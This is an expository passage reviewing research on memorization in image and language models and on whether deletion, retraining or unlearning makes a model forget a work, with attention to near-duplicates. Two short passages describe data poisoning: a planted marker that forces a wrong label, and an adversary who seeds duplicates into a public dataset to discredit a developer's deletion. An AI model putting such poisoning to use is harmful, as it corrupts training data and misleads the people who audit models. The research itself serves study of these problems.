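Users can trigger template copies by accident. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tried 108 ordinary product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding words such as "floral" or "galaxy". Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one recognizable template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in total. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" returned the face of a real person who had modelled clothes for a shop.

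Some outputs combined several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Standard similarity measures can miss this copying because neither the whole picture nor its background matches a single original. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses part of this problem by comparing the whole picture, the foreground and the background separately. Hand labels for 1,500 generated pictures showed that the same prompt could produce a copy on one attempt and a new picture on another. A few outputs without copying are therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten a picture.

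### Later generators

Stable Diffusion 2's developers removed duplicates from its training data with a perceptual hash, and Somepalli and colleagues found that version 2.1 almost never copied the large groups of duplicates that version 1.4 had copied. But when they ran 100,000 prompts from real users, about 1.2% of the outputs resembled a training picture closely enough to suggest copying. The true rate could be higher, because they searched only about 40% of the training data, or lower, because some matches were just simple textures.

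Deduplication may not be the only reason Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies less than version 1.4. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) points to a change in how the model processes captions. Version 1.4 fills the unused space after a short caption by repeating its end marker. The vector for that marker summarizes the whole caption, so the model receives dozens of near-copies of the summary. Version 2.1 uses a different filler. When Kim and No replaced the filler and hid the summary vector in version 1.4, copying fell sharply without retraining.

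The same new version introduced both changes, so comparing it with the old one cannot separate their effects. The experiment on version 1.4 also did not change the weights, so the model stopped producing the pictures but kept whatever it had learned about them.

Developers of newer models search for duplicates more thoroughly. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes using SSCD to avoid verbatim copies. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports removing about 20% of candidate pictures with SSCD. Its developers sorted pictures into 16,000 clusters and compared them only within each cluster, so they could miss a heavily edited copy that was sorted into a different cluster from the original. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that exact hashes removed 3 to 5% of a typical collection and perceptual hashes about 8% more.

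Those figures describe the training data and don't measure how often the finished models copy it. Yarkoni and colleagues took phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some recognizable template material, but less than the older models. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a beach towel advertisement but kept a person in the same pose. The researchers give examples but no copying rate. Kim and No note that no one has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux for memorization.

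### SpongeBob without SpongeBob pictures

CommonCanvas, which can draw Mickey Mouse though it was trained on Creative Commons photographs, shows how different a near-duplicate can be from the original. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports that one version also draws Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants, the last with his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. The researchers say the training data contain no copyrighted pictures of these characters.

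The model may have learned the characters from photographs of costumes and merchandise. A photographer can license a picture of someone dressed as SpongeBob, and the costume still shows the character's design. Alkhatib and colleagues consider it plausible that the model generalized from licensed photographs containing some of the characters' features. They print a training picture beside each character. The SpongeBob and Iron Man pictures have censor bars, which suggests that they show people in costume.

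Alternatively, the model might have combined ordinary features. The name SpongeBob SquarePants already suggests a sponge and square trousers, which the model could have learned from unrelated photographs. This explanation works less well for the teeth and tie, and hardly at all for Darth Vader, whose name doesn't describe his appearance, so something in training must have connected the two.

That connection may not have come from the photographs alone. Alkhatib and colleagues specify that the noise-removing part of CommonCanvas was trained from scratch. If the model's text encoder was trained elsewhere on captioned web pictures, it could already have associated "SpongeBob" with "yellow" and "cartoon".

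Costumes and merchandise seem the most likely main source, but the paper doesn't test this. It shows one or two chosen outputs per character and gives no success rate. A direct test would be to remove every photograph of a SpongeBob costume, toy or poster, retrain the model and try the same prompts. If the tie and teeth no longer appeared in the outputs, that would show they had come from the photographs.

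Alkhatib and colleagues argue that a model can reproduce a character even when its training data are "clean", leaving nothing to unlearn. But if the costume photographs are responsible, the data were clean only in the sense of having acceptable licences. The photographs still contained copies of the character's design, and a forget set of official SpongeBob pictures would have missed all of them.

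## If one copy is deleted and the model is retrained, is the work forgotten?

The work is usually not forgotten if other copies stay in the training data. Retraining from scratch is the most thorough form of unlearning, and researchers judge faster methods by how closely they match it. But it removes only the effect of the items selected for deletion. In experiments with text and pictures, retrained models could still reproduce deleted material, mostly because they had learned it from near-duplicates.

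### What exact unlearning promises

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) write in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that the output of unlearning should be close to that of retraining without the forget examples. If reposts of the footbridge article remain in the retain set, the retrained model, M_r, learns the article from them. A model that reproduces the article word for word can therefore fully satisfy this definition without resolving the newspaper's complaint.

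Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, introduced a measure of what retraining leaves behind. They study models that predict the properties of materials, where databases hold many closely related crystals. Their "deletion floor" is the expected loss on a deleted item after retraining:

Φ = E[loss of M_r on the deleted item]

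E averages over the randomness of training. A low floor means the retrained model still predicts the deleted item well. For a language model, this would mean it still gives high probabilities to the deleted article's words.

The floor limits how much forgetting a faithful unlearning method can achieve. Researchers use a number, ε, to describe how closely a method matches retraining. The probability of any outcome under one procedure may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, so ε = 0 means a perfect match. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.1, and the developer wants to raise the loss on the deleted item to 0.5. Polat and colleagues show that ε must then be at least ln 5, or about 1.6. At ε = 0, the developer cannot raise the loss above the floor. The newspaper may want the model to be worse at reciting the article than a retrained model would be, but that departs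 from the formal goal.

Near-duplicates left in the training data keep the retrained model's error on a deleted copy low. That error can't exceed the sum of three quantities: the model's error on a near-duplicate it trained on, the difference between its predictions for the two copies, and the difference between their true values. All three are small when the model fits its training data well and the copies are nearly the same.

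Polat and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some points belonged to families of related points. When they deleted the only member of a family and retrained the model, the median loss on the deleted point was 0.326 times the model's usual loss on new data. When one relative stayed in the data, the figure was 0.041, about an eighth as high. With 15 relatives left, it was 0.020, so the first relative accounted for most of the drop. The drop would probably be more gradual for text, since language models rarely memorize a passage from a single copy.

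The right result of a deletion therefore depends on the rest of the data. Radić and colleagues prove that different datasets can produce the same trained model, yet produce very different models when retrained after the same deletion. Someone who has only the model and the newspaper's page can't always work out what retraining would produce.

Some researchers reject retraining as the standard for unlearning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, argue that unlearning should remove all of an item's influence, including the influence it shares with similar items. Retraining can fail by that definition. The two sides disagree only about whether to call the result unlearning, not about how a retrained model behaves. The stricter definition is closer to what a newspaper means by forgetting, but applying it requires deciding what counts as a copy.

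### Deleting some of the copies

The logarithmic rule from the GPT-Neo measurements gives a rough idea of what partial deletion achieves. If a passage has 100 exact copies, deleting one lowers log₁₀ of the count by only 0.004. Deleting 90 lowers it by 1, half as much as deleting 99 would.

The table compares this with the steeper relationship that Kandpal and colleagues found when models generated text freely. The comparison is illustrative, because neither relationship describes every model and the steeper one comes from passages with one to ten copies.

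| Copies left out of 100 | Drop in log₁₀ of the count | Share of the drop from 100 copies to 1 | Fall in free generation if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.004 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 90 | 0.046 | 2% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.301 | 15% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | over 99.99% |

Under the logarithmic rule, if there are 100 copies, the first 90 deletions have as much effect as the next nine. A newspaper that gets half of the copies removed would see little change when it prompts the model with the article's opening. The same deletions could make the model much less likely to produce the article unprompted. The newspaper could therefore report little change and the developer a large drop, with both reports accurate.

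Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured directly how much difference one copy makes in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned the GPT-Neo 1.3B model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its original answer and four variants, each with one token replaced.

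For every record, the researchers compared the models trained with it and the models trained without it:

influence = average loss without the record − average loss with it

Leaving a unique record out of training raised the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41. For records with near-duplicates, the increase was only 0.50, because the model could still learn much of the same content from the remaining versions. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1) of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the unique records. Looking only at the effect of deletion would therefore make the records with near-duplicates seem safer.

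The same pattern appeared in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of the data and looked for pictures whose influence on the model's prediction for them was barely larger than some other picture's. In the most extreme case, the picture's own influence was 0.6680 and a near-duplicate's was 0.6681. Deleting the near-duplicate would have affected the model's memory of the picture about as much as deleting the picture itself.

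### Why privacy guarantees weaken

Some developers try to make deletion unnecessary by limiting what a model can learn from any single item. The formal version of this is differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one item, and let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that recite the footbridge article. A training procedure A has a guarantee of ε if:

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in S)

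Polat and colleagues use this inequality to compare unlearning with retraining. Practical guarantees also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, which the examples below leave out. When ε is small, the model is nearly what it would have been without the item, so there is little to unlearn.

The guarantee covers one item. To compare a dataset that has k copies of an article with one that has none, remove the copies one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, so the k removals together give:

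e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 1, training on one copy can multiply the chance of a given output by at most about 2.7, and training on ten copies by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose a model trained on no copies had a one in a million chance of reciting a certain passage. The upper limit on that chance would be 2.7 in a million after one copy and 2.2% after ten. After 14 copies it would exceed 100%, so the guarantee would no longer restrict how likely the model is to recite the passage.

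This is a worst-case bound, so the model may be far less likely to recite the passage than it allows. But k has to include every altered copy that could affect the outcome, because a fuzzy duplicate counts as a separate item under the guarantee.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model of the same name, with 1 billion weights, trained entirely with differential privacy. The team limited how far each example could push the weights and added random noise to the updates. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and it counts repeated sequences as separate items. The 900-word footbridge article is about 1,200 tokens long, so even one copy would take up more than one sequence.

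VaultGemma's developers sampled documents from their better sources more often, so a document could appear in training up to seven times. The privacy bound is e², or about 7, for a single sequence and e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, for seven repeats, before counting copies on other websites.

Google found no memorization in the finished VaultGemma model. It ran a 50-token completion test on about a million samples from the training data, counting a continuation as memorized even if up to 10% of its tokens differed. The earlier Gemma models, all trained without differential privacy, had each memorized a detectable amount. VaultGemma may therefore memorize much less than its privacy guarantee allows, even for some repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences the model was most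 likely to have memorized. A sample spread evenly across the training data would contain few heavily copied works.

The protection also makes the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. Its developers compare its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### Deleting every exact copy

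A newspaper could ask the developer to find and delete every exact copy of an article, not just the newspaper's own page, and then retrain the model. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues tested how well this works for many short passages.

The researchers first trained language models with about 300 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these 50-token passages. They deleted those passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on what was left, and repeated the test.

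They tried four filters. The weakest removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens, wherever they occurred. The others also removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the memorized passages. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model:

| What the filter removed | Share of training text removed | Deleted passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
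| Exact copies only | 0.05% | 40% |
| Any stretch sharing 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8% |
| Any stretch sharing 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Any stretch sharing 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact filtering, the new model could still complete about 61,000 of the deleted passages word for word. The share of deleted passages completed was about the same for the other two larger models and slightly higher, at 48%, for the smallest.

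The second row is the best evidence that near-duplicates were responsible. Removing about another half a percent of the training text cut the share of passages that survived from 40% to 8%. Most of the passages that survived exact filtering must therefore have depended on text that shared at least 20 consecutive tokens with one of the deleted passages.

Liu and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates directly. The search took a lot of computation, so they ran it for only six surviving passages, two from each of the three weaker filters. All six had near-duplicates within 20 token edits in the original training data. One passage was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. Other pages quoted it with small differences, such as "where in" for "wherein", so an exact search did not find them.

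The five-token filter left few survivors, but it discarded almost a third of the training text when filtering against about 150,000 passages. A filter for one article would remove much less, though it would still delete parts of unrelated pages that shared a common phrase with it, such as "at the end of the".

Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model, which is the procedure other unlearning methods try to imitate. The retrained model still produced many of the deleted passages, so they conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text.

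### Counting patterns and famous quotations

Many of the surviving passages, however, are trivial. After five-token filtering, they included the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet, a numbered list of U.S. presidents and a row of hyphens. A model can continue these without remembering any particular page. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a set of slides about the paper, Liu (2025) attributes the surviving passages to near-duplicates that are hard to detect or to harmless generalization.

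The objection is largely right about the last 1%. To check it, Liu and colleagues tested whether two other models could complete the same passages, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different web text, and a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. They also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each passage was a simple pattern. By all three measures, stricter filters left a larger share of predictable patterns. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively written a deleted text.

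It is less convincing for the 40% that survived exact filtering. The paper prints 20 of these passages, chosen at random, and most are standard text from particular websites, such as instructions for citing a study guide, an invitation to research a surname and a description of the moon's phase on a certain date. Such text exists in thousands of versions with a different name or date filled in. Two others, definitions of dyslexia and the Internet of Things, read like widely copied text. None of the 20 looks like a news report or a page from a novel.

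The 40% figure can't be used as an estimate for a typical article, because it describes passages that a fairly small model had already memorized from a fairly small corpus. Website templates are heavily overrepresented among those passages. The model would probably forget an article with no near-duplicates after exact filtering, but an article with hundreds of reworked versions could be harder to forget than average.

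Famous quotations should be treated differently from counting patterns and multiplication tables, because they survive deletion through widespread copying rather than because anyone could work them out. One example is a version of the Declaration of Independence with the words "(and women)" added after "all men". The model could still complete this version after every exact copy was deleted, presumably because the original wording and other variants remained in the training data. A songwriter who wants a model to forget a much-quoted chorus faces the same problem.

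In the experiment, Liu and colleagues also removed more than most requests would cover, because they deleted every exact copy of each passage, not just the one at a specified web address.

### Learning a text from altered fragments

Shilov and colleagues always included one exact copy when they measured altered copies, so they could not tell whether altered copies are enough on their own. Liu and colleagues' second experiment suggests they can be.

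The researchers chose recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' existing training data, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip. They made many altered and fragmentary versions of each text, so that no long run of tokens matched the original. They then trained existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on these versions alone.

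Many of the models could then complete the original text exactly or almost exactly, sometimes after only a few dozen training steps. Some kinds of alteration worked much less well than others. Larger models generally did better, and the smaller ones failed on the harder versions. But where the method worked, a search for matching runs of words would have found no copy of the text in the added training data.

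The experiment shows that a model can assemble a text that never appeared whole in its training data, so a model may still be able to produce a work even if every complete copy was deleted before training. It doesn't show that ordinary web copies would have the same effect. The researchers trained only on versions of a text about 250 tokens long, using up to 2,000 of them, whereas a web corpus scatters a few altered copies among billions of other documents. They report that they did not manage to reproduce the result with natural data. Still, some of their alterations resemble excerpts and bad transcriptions, which are common online.

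### Deleted pictures whose duplicates stay

Experiments on pictures can test this more directly, because researchers can delete one set of copies and keep the other. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Duplication* with image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. They added duplicates of 600 training pictures to the data and trained a model. Then they deleted the duplicates, kept the originals, and retrained from scratch.

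In one version, both sets of pictures carried a planted marker that trained the model to give them a chosen wrong label. The marker worked on 99.98% of the pictures before the deletion and 99.96% after retraining, as expected, because the model learned the same association from the remaining pictures. A feature shared by all the copies can therefore survive the deletion of half of them, but the result reveals little about the model's memory of individual pictures.

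A second version used no marker and measured how often the model labelled the deleted pictures correctly. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Pictures | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted duplicates | 85.8% | 72.2% |
| Originals that stayed | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| New test pictures | 68.1% | 67.8% |

The retrained model was more accurate on the deleted pictures than on new ones, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the copies that stayed. But retraining removed about three quarters of the original advantage, leaving a gap of 4.4 percentage points, or about 26 of the 600 pictures. Identical pictures would have scored the same, so the deleted ones in this test were presumably altered copies. When the researchers deleted 2,000 pictures, the gap disappeared, with 67.8% accuracy on the deleted pictures and 68.0% on new ones.

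The gap between deleted and new pictures was clearer in ResNet, a more capable network. After retraining, it correctly labelled 87.2% of the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures and 80.7% of new ones. On photographs of house numbers, it correctly labelled all of the deleted pictures and 94.4% of new ones.

Ye and colleagues also tested searching for duplicates and deleting those too. Their deduplication program found about half of them. After retraining, accuracy was 75.9% on the deleted pictures and 68.8% on new ones. When the researchers assumed the search had found every duplicate, the figures were 69.5% and 67.7%. Retraining worked well only if the developer had found nearly all the copies.

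A classifier's accuracy is a crude measure of memory, because a model can label a picture correctly without retaining its details. Xu and colleagues used a finer test, which reconstructs training pictures from the model. They deleted chosen pictures from three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects), retrained from scratch and compared the reconstructions with the originals.

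After retraining, the reconstructions looked little like the deleted pictures if the training data had contained no similar ones. They still looked much like the deleted pictures if altered versions had stayed in the data, even though most of those versions had considerably different pixels.

The researchers compared each deleted picture with the closest reconstruction they could find, so they may have recovered one of the altered versions that the model was still trained on. They also tested only a few pictures from each set. But for a photographer who wants a picture forgotten, it makes little difference whether the model reproduces the original or something very similar.

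### A dispute with an honest developer

Ye and colleagues point out that an adversary could use this effect to discredit a developer. The adversary puts duplicates of another person's pictures into a public dataset, and the developer trains on it. The adversary then asks the developer to remove the duplicates. The developer deletes them and retrains, at considerable cost. The adversary tests the new model, shows that it still recognizes the pictures, and accuses the developer of never having removed them.

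A developer could delete one copy of a work, retrain the model, and find that it still reproduces the work because near-duplicates remained in the training data. An auditor could see the same output if the developer had deleted nothing, so the output can't prove that the developer ignored a removal request.

The same dispute could arise without any bad intent. Suppose a blogger reposted the footbridge article and now wants everything on the blog removed from a model. The developer deletes the blog from the training data and retrains the model, but it still completes the blogger's page word for word because the newspaper's page contains the same text.

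The developer has no good way to prevent this. Deleting every copy would remove the newspaper's article at the request of someone who doesn't own it. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues assume that a developer refuses requests about material it recognizes as duplicated. Under that policy, the developer would also refuse a request from the newspaper to remove its footbridge article, which is duplicated only because other people copied it. The developer could instead honour the request and say which other copies remain, but only if it can find them.

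## Can a trained model be edited to forget a work it saw in many versions?

Editing a trained model can stop it from giving a particular answer, and it takes far less computation than retraining. But it works less well on content the model learned from many versions. Even when the edit seems to succeed, the model often still produces the content in different words, or when a tester asks for it differently.

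### A loss with two parts

Most approximate unlearning methods train the existing model a little further on a new loss. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write it as a sum of two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is an average over the forget set, and it falls as the model gets worse at producing that material. L_retain is the ordinary training loss on a sample of other text, which keeps the model from losing its general abilities. α sets the weight of L_retain. Methods differ mainly in their choice of L_forget.

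Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It reverses ordinary training by lowering log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted text. Since log p has no lower limit, the method can keep lowering it indefinitely, which can wreck the model. When Krishnan and colleagues looked for workable settings on a model with 7 billion weights, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer that a person has rejected. It compares p with p₀, the text's probability before unlearning began. Rearranged from the version that Yu, He and colleagues (2025) give in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, its loss is:

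L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The setting β controls how quickly NPO's push against the text fades. The push is 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the text's probability is a tenth of its original value, so the method does less and less damage as the text becomes less likely. A simpler variant, SimNPO, leaves out the comparison with p₀.

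Refusal training works differently. It teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted material.

A copy of the work in the retain sample counteracts the forgetting. Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to the footbridge article, and exact reposts make up a share c of the retain sample. The forget part lowers the article's probability with a strength of 1, while the reposts raise it with a strength of αc. Krishnan and colleagues used α = 20 for their smaller models. At that setting, the reposts would cancel the forgetting completely if they made up 5% of the sample, and would weaken it by a fifth if they made up 1%. Under NPO with β = 1, reposts at 1% would stop the forgetting once the article was a ninth as likely as before, because the two effects would then be equal. Altered copies also counteract the forgetting, to the extent that their gradients resemble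 the article's.

One news story would rarely make up 1% of a general text sample, so this direct conflict matters most for widely quoted works, or when the developer fills the retain sample with closely related material. A more common obstacle is that the copies strengthened the model's memory of the work before unlearning began.

### Ten biographies instead of one

Krishnan and colleagues measured this using biographies of 10,000 invented people. A program wrote the biographies from randomly chosen sentence templates, so a birth date might follow "was born on" or "came into the world on." For one group, the program wrote ten times as many biographies per person, stating the same facts in different words. The researchers trained small models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people.

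The researchers then had the models unlearn one kind of fact, such as each person's employer, for either the repeated group or a group without extra biographies. The forget set contained only questions and answers, not the biographies. Afterwards, they asked the questions again and had the models complete sentences from biographies.

With gradient ascent on the smallest model, the question score fell below 20% for both groups, so a test using only questions would have shown no effect of repetition. On sentence completions, however, the model kept about 20 percentage points more of its score for the people with repeated biographies than for the others. The pattern was similar with SimNPO and with larger models. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while failing the questions, which suggests that the gap between apparent and actual forgetting grows with model size.

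Refusal training was the exception, as repetition made no difference when the method removed almost nothing of what the models knew about anyone. The models learned to say "I don't know", but their completion score never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models just memorized the new reply, which had not appeared in their earlier training.

The experiment shows that a fact taught through ten reworded texts is harder to unlearn than a fact taught through one, but not how much of the difference comes from the rewording. The repeated group had both more biographies and more varied wording, and no group had ten identical copies for comparison.

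To see whether real facts behave similarly, the researchers tested OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. For capitals, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia, they counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" appeared together about 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" 44,341 times. The model lost rare facts more readily than common ones. In some tests it could still answer reworded questions about the common facts. In others it stopped answering, but when shown the right answer and asked whether it was true or false, the model did almost as well as before.

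These counts measure how often two names appear together, not how many copies of a passage exist. They are better evidence about the council clerk, whose name appears beside the accusation in many articles, than about the newspaper's prose. A common fact may also be harder to remove because the model can infer it from related facts.

### Rewordings that the request leaves out

Xu and colleagues tested what happens to the other versions when a developer unlearns only one. They trained language models with 1 to 3 billion weights on questions and answers, including 50 paraphrases of each target item. They then unlearned only the target, using eight methods that included variants of gradient ascent and NPO, and measured how closely the model's answers to the paraphrased questions still matched the correct answers.

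In the smallest Llama model, seven of the eight methods for unlearning one version weakened the others without removing them. The model's answers were worse than before unlearning but better than before it had learned the material. The eighth method went further, but only by damaging the model's ability to answer.

Learning the paraphrases also tended to make the target harder to remove. After unlearning, models that had learned the target together with its paraphrases usually answered the target question better than models that had learned the target alone. This matches the researchers' results for retrained image models.

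In another test, Xu and colleagues trained the model on the target without its paraphrases, then used unlearning methods to remove the target. Afterward, the model could still answer paraphrased questions better than before it had learned the target. The researchers attributed this to similar items in the training data, but this test had excluded them. It seems more likely that the methods suppressed the reply to one wording of the question and left much of the answer in the model. If so, a model could still remember a work that has no copies after an edit that targets only the work's exact text.

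### Why the order of training matters

A model's training history can also affect whether it forgets a paraphrase along with the original. Yu and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. For each of 40 harmful requests, they wrote three replies: a refusal and two harmful answers that differed in wording. They trained the model on each kind of reply in a separate stage, and repeated this for all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent on one wording of the harmful answers and tracked the probability of the other.

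In four of the six models, only the targeted wording became unlikely. In the other two, the paraphrase also became unlikely, and both wordings ended up less likely than the refusal. All six models had seen the same data and received the same treatment, so the order of training alone determined whether the paraphrase stayed likely.

A proof for a much simpler kind of model helps explain this. Take two linear models trained on the same data in different orders, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is:

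Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. Any part of Δ₀ that the forget set acts on grows exponentially. If M enlarges that part by 10% at each step, it reaches about 117 times its original size after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the same retrained model.

Language models are not linear, but Yu and colleagues saw similar divergence in models of up to 14 billion weights. After identical unlearning, the damage to some models' mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of their earlier training. Forgetting was usually slowest when unlearning came right after the model had learned the material.

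A developer who trains on web pages first and selected news articles later might therefore get a different result from one who does the reverse, even with the same 40 footbridge pages. But the evidence on paraphrases comes from only six small models, and ordinary training mixes most web copies together in a single stage. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone.

### One copy or two?

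Another problem is that methods using only the model and the forget set can't always determine what retraining would produce, as Radić and colleagues proved. Suppose one developer's dataset contains a passage once and another's contains it twice. For simplicity, assume the training program records which passages occur but not how often, so both developers get the same model. Each then receives a request to delete one copy.

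If unlearning should match retraining without the deleted copy, the model should lose the passage when the developer had one copy and keep it when the developer had two. But the unlearning method starts from the same model and the same passage in both cases, so it must erase the passage with the same probability, q. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q for the developer with one copy and q for the developer with two, so at least one of them faces an error rate of 50% or more.

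The proofs by Radić and colleagues cover several simple learning programs. One is like a program that learns an exam's pass mark by taking the lowest passing score it has seen. If the lowest pass is 50 in two sets of results, the program learns a pass mark of 50 from both, even if the next lowest is 51 in one set and 80 in the other. If someone then deletes the 50, the new mark should be 51 for the first set and 80 for the second, but the program cannot determine which from the old mark alone. To handle the deletion of up to m results correctly, it would have to store roughly m times as much information as the pass mark contains.

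No such proof exists for language models. Their weights do change with the number of copies, so a method might estimate the count from the model. Searching the training data for the other copies is more dependable, but it only shows what retraining would produce. If the newspaper wants the passage gone from both models, the developer has to add the remaining copies to the forget set.

### A textbook about Harry Potter

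Xu and colleagues found that a larger forget set helps. In their image tests, they deleted each target picture along with its five altered versions and retrained the model. The pictures they could then reconstruct no longer looked much like the target. On a set of clothing pictures, the extra deletions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.5%. For language models, they wrote new paraphrases of the target and unlearned these too, while adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. The model then answered paraphrased questions about as well as it had before learning the material. Adding noise without the paraphrases worked much less reliably.

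Nobody could list every review, fan page and plot summary of a famous novel, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write the forget set. Given only the subject "Harry Potter", GPT-4o-mini named ten subtopics and listed points about each for four kinds of reader, from schoolchildren to doctoral students. It then wrote five textbook-style chapters on each of the 800 points. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

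The experiments covered several models and unlearning methods. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the forget set. The Harry Potter quiz is multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The other two columns show whether the model kept its general abilities.

| Forget set | Harry Potter quiz | School mathematics | General exam (MMLU) |
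|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.6% | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| Excerpts from the novels | 36.8% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| Textbook written in one step | 36.5% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
| Textbook written in all three steps | 26.2% | 73.3% | 61.1% |

The full textbook removed nearly all of the quiz knowledge and did little other harm. Excerpts from the novels left almost a quarter of the model's original advantage over guessing and ruined its ability to do mathematics. Zhu and colleagues attribute the textbook's success to its varied sentences, since the less varied one-step version did worse. The textbook may also have worked better because it states facts about the story directly, as the quiz does, while a page of the novel is mostly ordinary English narrative that the model needs for other purposes.

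But the quiz tests facts about the story, not the novels' wording. A model could fail every question and still recite the first chapter when given its opening line, which this experiment did not test. The researchers also chose their settings partly by quiz score, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results on new questions.

Traces of an author's style can remain after a model loses both kinds of knowledge. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models on translations of old Dutch literary works, then used NPO to make the models forget them. Another language model compared the output with the originals for features such as narrative voice, character and plot. Unlearning greatly reduced the similarity but left detectable traces of style. Some of these traces may not come from the books, because the models' writing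 already slightly resembled the books before this training.

Scharrenberg and Sun also cite Jia and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can pass tests on the forget set and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. There is a lot of this material for Harry Potter, and a forget set of excerpts contains none of it. A model with low scores may also retain knowledge that further training or a different prompt would bring back.

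### Protecting what looks similar

Other researchers think similar items should be protected. When a developer makes a model unlearn one person's photograph, the model may get worse at recognizing a similar photograph whose owner never asked for it to be unlearned. Krishnan and colleagues saw such damage in experiments on invented people. When the smallest model unlearned some people's employers, its score on questions about people outside the request fell by about 25%.

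Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried to prevent this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Their starting point was an existing method that finds the weights most important to the forgotten pictures, resets them to random values and retrains them on the rest. It scores the importance of a weight w as |w · g|, where g is the gradient of the loss for that weight. The new version calculates the score for both sets and uses the difference:

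score = max(score on forget set − score on retain set, 0)

A weight that matters at least as much to the retained pictures scores zero, so the method is unlikely to reset it.

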